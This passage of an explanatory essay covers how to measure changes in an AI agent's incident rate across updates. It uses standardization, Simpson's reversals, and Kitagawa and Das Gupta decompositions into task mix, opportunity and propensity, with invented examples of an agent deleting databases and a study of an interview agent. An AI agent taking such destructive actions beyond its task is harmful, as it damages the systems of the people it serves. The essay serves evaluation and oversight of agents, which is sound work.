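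There is a good case for holding the mix fixed even then. A developer can't decide what customers will do with its model, and different customers will react differently to the same improvement. A standardized rate describes the agent in a form that a new customer can apply to her own work. Without one, a developer whose model people trust could score worse than one whose model people avoid.

The argument for using the total is that people suffer the incidents that occur, not the ones that would have occurred at last year's mix. An insurer has to pay for all 12,864. A company deciding whether to release an update should want to know if users will respond by dropping their safeguards, and a standardized rate can't show this. But the total may need a wider comparison. If engineers used to do the extra server work by hand, they sometimes deleted databases too, and the retraining has also prevented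 the incidents they would have caused.

Both sides are right because they are answering different questions. The standardized rate, which holds the mix of situations fixed, measures whether the agent behaves better in the same situations, while the total measures whether releasing it led to more harm. Using one figure to answer the other question is a mistake, such as when a developer cites a lower standardized rate as proof that an update reduced harm.

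### Strata that the update itself has changed

Stratifying by something the update influenced can cause a worse problem than leaving out part of the effect. In another invented example, a company has equal amounts of low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk work, with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 incidents per million episodes. An update lowers each rate by a fifth. Before the update, users gave the agent broad access only for low-risk work. Afterwards, they trust it more and give it broad access for medium-risk work too. For simplicity, suppose broader access adds no risk itself.

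| Access | Incidents per million before | Incidents per million after |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100 | 440 |
| Limited | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| All work | 2,033 | 1,627 |

The rate rises at both permission levels but falls in the total. This is a full Simpson's reversal, but this time only the total shows the correct direction of change. Medium-risk work moved from limited to broad access. It had been the safest work in the limited-access group and became the most dangerous in the broad-access group, so the move raised both averages. An evaluator who stratified by permission level would conclude that the update had made the agent more dangerous at both levels, when it had made every kind of work safer.

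She would get the right answer by stratifying on how risky the work is, which the update didn't change. Permission level is known before an episode starts, so it works as a stratum for estimating one agent's incident rate. But comparing two versions also requires strata that the new version couldn't have affected.

An evaluator often can't tell why the mix changed. Permissions can widen even if the agent doesn't improve. For example, Claude Code users turn on full auto-approval more often as they gain experience. A before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of such trends with the effect of the update.

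Releasing the update to a random half of the users separates its effect from that of outside changes, because outside changes affect both halves. Suppose infrastructure work grows to 12% of episodes for users who keep the old agent and to 20% for those who get the new one. The old agent then has 9,688 incidents per million and the new one 12,864. The total effect of the update is the difference, 3,176 per million. A comparison with the previous year would have given 8,769.

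The same trial can also compare the two agents' behaviour on the same mix. With the old group's mix, the new agent would have 7,750 incidents per million, a fifth fewer than the old one. The company would know that the retraining had improved the agent's behaviour but that its users' response had more than cancelled the benefit. It could then keep the new agent and restrict its access to the servers.

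## Dividing a change in risk into mix, opportunity and propensity

Most companies release an update to everyone at once, so they have no randomised trial of its effects. The company in the retraining example would know that its rate had risen by 8,769 incidents per million episodes, from 4,095 to 12,864, and that infrastructure work had grown while the agent's propensity fell. It can still work out how much of the rise is associated with each change, using methods that demographers developed for birth and death rates.

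### Choosing a reference mix

The standardized rate in the retraining example came from *direct standardization*, which applies each version's rates to the same reference mix. With the old mix as the reference, the rate fell by 819 incidents per million, from 4,095 to 3,276. With the new mix, it falls by 3,216, from 16,080 to 12,864. Both are falls of a fifth, but the absolute size of the fall depends on the reference mix.

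When rates rise in some strata and fall in others, the choice of reference population can determine whether the standardized rate rises or falls. *Age Standardization of Death Rates* (Anderson and Rosenberg, 1998) gives an example from American cancer deaths. Between 1979 and 1995, the cancer death rate fell by 33% among people under 25 and by 20% among those aged 25 to 64, but rose by 15% among those 65 and over. The overall rate fell by 0.7% when standardized to the American population of 1940, in which 6.8% of people were 65 or over, but rose by 3.8% when standardized to the population projected for 2000, in which 12.6% were.

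Anderson and Rosenberg say there is no correct reference population, though it shouldn't be abnormal relative to the populations under study. American health agencies were using at least three at the time, which confused people who used the figures, so the government told them all to adopt the 2000 population. Agent developers have no common standard, so a developer should fix its reference mix, like its strata, before seeing the results. If it also publishes the rates for each stratum, a customer can substitute her own mix.

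Direct standardization also needs a reliable rate in every stratum. *Rates and Rate Standardization*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer agency (IARC), shows this with an invented group that has 20 deaths and only one member over 85. The group's standardized death rate is 24% above the general population's if that person dies and 22% below it if that person survives. An agent's standardized rate can swing in the same way if a stratum has few tests but a large weight in the reference mix.

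### Why indirectly standardized rates may not be comparable

*Indirect standardization* applies reference rates to each version's own mix to get an expected number of incidents, then divides the actual number by the expected one. If the old agent's rates are the reference, the expected number for the new mix is 16,080 incidents per million. The retrained agent produced 12,864, so its ratio is 0.80.

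The analyst needs only the total number of incidents under the new version, not the number in each stratum. This helps when incidents are few or the reports don't say what kind of work the agent was doing. The ratio is also steadier. In IARC's example, the one uncertain death changes it only from 0.87 to 0.91.

The drawback is that each ratio is weighted by its own group's mix. Another invented example from IARC compares the deaths in two groups with the number expected at the general population's rates:

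| | Ages 20–44 | Ages 45–64 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: actual / expected deaths | 100 / 200 (50%) | 1,600 / 800 (200%) | 1,700 / 1,000 (170%) |
| Group 2: actual / expected deaths | 80 / 120 (67%) | 180 / 60 (300%) | 260 / 180 (144%) |

Group 1 does better at both ages but worse in total, because most of its expected deaths are at the age where both groups do badly. The New Jersey Department of Health therefore advises comparing an indirectly standardized rate only with the rate in the standard population, not with another indirectly standardized rate. If a developer reports that version 2 had 0.80 times the incidents expected from version 1's rates, and version 3 had 0.85 times, we can't conclude that version 3 is worse than version 2.

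### Kitagawa's split into two parts

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two rates into a part for the mix and a part for the rates within strata. Write w for a stratum's share of episodes and r for its incident rate before the update, and w′ and r′ for the same quantities afterwards. The stratum's contribution to the total changes by w′r′ − wr, which we can rewrite as

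w′r′ − wr = (w′ − w) × (r + r′)/2 + (r′ − r) × (w + w′)/2

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives four terms that cancel and two copies of (w′r′ − wr)/2, so the equation is exact. The first product is the change in share times the average rate, and the second is the change in rate times the average share. Summing each product over the strata gives the two parts.

| Incidents per million episodes | Change in mix | Change in rates within strata |
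|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | −0.15 × 90 = −13.5 | −20 × 0.875 = −17.5 |
| Infrastructure administration | 0.15 × 72,000 = +10,800 | −16,000 × 0.125 = −2,000 |
| Total | +10,787 | −2,018 |

The two totals add up to the rise of 8,769. Direct standardization also gives the second total if the reference is the average of the old and new mixes, with 12.5% infrastructure work. On that mix, the rate falls from 10,088 to 8,070.

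An analyst might instead measure both effects from the starting point. Changing only the mix adds 11,985 incidents per million, and changing only the rates removes 819. Together they give an increase of 11,166, which is 2,397 more than the actual increase. This difference, called the *interaction*, arises because neither calculation counts the retrained agent's greater safety in the extra infrastructure work.

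Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, argues against reporting an interaction. The American birth rate fell by 3.536 births per thousand people between 1940 and 1988. Measured from 1940, changes in birth rates at each age account for 2.940 of the fall and changes in the population's age and sex structure account for 0.620. Together these exceed the actual fall by 0.024, and an interaction term would make up the difference. Kitagawa's method, which uses averages of the two years as weights, gives 2.928 and 0.608, which add up exactly. She argued that rates and composition seldom change independently, so the average composition over the period is a sensible set of weights.

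Averaging divides the interaction equally between the two parts, a convention that the data don't require. The choice hardly matters for the birth rate, where the interaction is under 1% of the change. In the retraining example, the interaction is larger than the −2,018 attributed to the agent's rates, so a careful analyst would also report the unaveraged figures.

### Separating opportunity from propensity

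Kitagawa's second part combines opportunity and propensity. Because the opportunity rates haven't changed so far, the −2,018 is entirely due to propensity. Now suppose the company also removed some of the agent's server permissions that year, cutting the opportunity rate in infrastructure work from 40% to 30%. The new incident rate is 9,664 per million, and the rise to explain is 5,569.

One approach is to change the factors one at a time, from their old values to their new ones, and record how much the total moves at each step. There are six possible orders:

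| Order of the changes | Mix | Opportunity | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, opportunity, propensity | +11,985 | −4,000 | −2,416 |
| Mix, propensity, opportunity | +11,985 | −3,200 | −3,216 |
| Opportunity, mix, propensity | +8,985 | −1,000 | −2,416 |
| Opportunity, propensity, mix | +7,188 | −1,000 | −619 |
| Propensity, mix, opportunity | +9,588 | −3,200 | −819 |
| Propensity, opportunity, mix | +7,188 | −800 | −819 |
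| Average of the six | +9,487 | −2,200 | −1,718 |

Every row adds up to 5,569, but the split between the changes depends on the order. Removing permissions prevented 4,000 incidents per million in one order and 800 in another, because it prevents more when there is more infrastructure work and the agent is more willing to misbehave. It prevented more incidents than the retraining in the first row but fewer in the third. A team that wanted credit for its own change could therefore choose the order that favored it.

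The averages in the last row favour no order, and Das Gupta gives a formula that produces them directly. With o and p for a stratum's old opportunity rate and propensity, and o′ and p′ for the new ones, the stratum's contribution to the mix part is

(w′ − w) × [(op + o′p′)/3 + (op′ + o′p)/6]

The weights of 1/3 and 1/6 come from counting the six orders in which the three factors can change. The mix changes first in two orders, when both other factors have their old values, and last in two, when both have their new values. In the remaining two it changes second, when one of the other factors has its old value and the other has its new one. For infrastructure work the formula gives 0.15 × [(0.080 + 0.048)/3 + (0.064 + 0.060)/6], or 9,500 per million, and routine coding subtracts 13.5 per million. Swapping the letters in the formula gives the opportunity and propensity parts.

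Das Gupta applied this method to Taiwan's birth rate, which fell from 38.77 to 27.20 per thousand between 1960 and 1970. The birth rate has the same form as the agent's incident rate. The strata are age groups, and the mix is the share of the population made up of women in each group. The share of those women who were married corresponds to opportunity, because the data attribute all births to married women, and births per married woman correspond to propensity. Lower fertility within marriage accounts for 7.29 points of the 11.57-point fall, a smaller married share for 2.72, and the changing mix of ages and sexes for 1.56.

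### The parts depend on the strata and are not causes

Suppose the company hadn't divided its episodes into strata. Its overall opportunity rate rose from 2.95% to 6.80%, and its opportunity-weighted propensity rose from 13.9% to 14.2%, so Kitagawa's formula would assign +5,408 incidents per million to opportunity and +161 to propensity. The retraining would look slightly harmful because of the same Simpson's reversal described earlier.

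Strata that are too broad can cause the same mistake less visibly. In the earlier example, infrastructure work was divided into urgent repairs and scheduled maintenance. Suppose urgent repairs grew from half of that work to three quarters, while the agent stayed the same. If the evaluator kept infrastructure work as one stratum, its opportunity rate would rise from 40% to 55%, and its opportunity-weighted propensity from 31% to 34%. She would wrongly attribute these increases to the agent, when they came from the change in mix.

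The parts also depend on the choice of factors. She could describe the same episodes by the total number of opportunities, how those opportunities are spread over the strata, and the propensity in each stratum. Das Gupta's method would then assign +5,458 to the number of opportunities, +1,679 to where they arise, and −1,568 to propensity. This split is as valid as the earlier one and adds up to the same total, but the propensity part is 9% smaller, and the benefit of removing permissions no longer appears separately. Das Gupta notes the same problem with the Taiwanese data, where writing the birth rate as a different product gives different parts.

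The split also doesn't show what caused any of the changes. Das Gupta warns that hidden forces may lie behind the numbers assigned to each factor. The +9,487 for mix would be the same whether or not the retraining had led engineers to give the agent more server work.

### A release that improved one score and worsened another

A study of a deployed agent shows what goes wrong when the records needed to split a change in risk don't exist. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, examined Zara, which conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews, in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. They also flagged critical failures, such as lost data, a dropped session or sound that stayed out of sync with the picture. These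 failures are malfunctions rather than harmful choices by the agent, but a change in their rate raises the same questions.

On 12 April the firm released a new voice model, new speech software and a heavily rewritten prompt. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before the release with the two after it. The score for conversation structure rose by 0.37 standard deviations, and the critical-failure rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. The release may have improved the conversation but introduced a new fault. Because there were only four batches, Zhang and Esposito treat these figures as rough and don't claim that the release caused the changes.

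They also couldn't rule out a change in who was being interviewed. Judging by the firm's job postings, software roles grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The recordings don't identify the job or the candidate, so nobody could compare failure rates within each type of role.

Kitagawa's formula allows a rough check. A 10-point shift towards software roles changes the overall failure rate by a tenth of the difference in failure rates between software and other interviews. For the shift to raise the overall rate by 4.7 points, the failure rate would have to be 47 points higher in software interviews than in others. That is implausible, since no batch had an overall critical-failure rate above 11.1%. So if the scored interviews had roughly the same mix of roles as the postings, the shift in roles probably explains only a small part of the rise. The check doesn't cover changes that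 the postings don't record, such as more candidates with poor internet connections.

The recordings may also be at fault. When a candidate lost the connection and rejoined, the system could start a second recording that overwrote the first, and a reviewer might have scored the damaged file as a failure by the agent. The firm's records don't show when this defect began. A count of interrupted calls in each batch would have shown how often this problem could arise, in the way an opportunity rate does.

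Two later problems would affect any firm that compares versions. The largest jump in the overall score, 0.34 standard deviations, came around 1 June, when the firm had logged no release for seven weeks. A second regular reviewer, who joined in late May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw scores therefore barely rose over the five months, although the adjusted ones improved by 0.53. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because the first reviewer scored part of every batch. They point out that scores from an AI judge need the same correction when the judge's version changes.

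### The minimum to publish

To let readers make these calculations themselves, a before-and-after report should give four things for each stratum and each version: its share of episodes, its opportunity rate, the agent's propensity, and the number of trials behind each estimate. For the running example, with the reduced permissions, all of that fits in a small table of invented counts:

| | Routine, before | Routine, after | Infrastructure, before | Infrastructure, after |
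|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes | 95% | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Logged episodes with the option | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Tests in which the agent took it | 5 of 500 | 4 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80 of 500 |

The company should report the standardized rate alongside the raw one. The raw rate rose from 4,095 to 9,664 incidents per million, while the rate standardized to the old mix fell from 4,095 to 2,476. The standardized rate doesn't measure the agent's behaviour alone, because about half of the fall comes from removing permissions. With both the mix and the opportunity rates held at their old values, the new rate would have been 3,276.

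The propensity part of the split was −1,718 incidents per million. With 500 tests per stratum for each version, its 95% interval runs from about −3,700 to +300, even if we treat the mix and the opportunity rates as known exactly. So the company couldn't be confident that retraining had helped. Four times as many tests would narrow the interval to between about −2,700 and −700.

A developer unwilling to reveal how its customers use an agent could still publish the opportunity rates, propensities and trial counts. A customer could then combine these with her own mix, provided that her systems offer harmful options about as often as those in the developer's logs. But without the developer's mix, outsiders could not check its raw rate or tell whether that rate fell because the agent behaved more safely or because it was given safer work.
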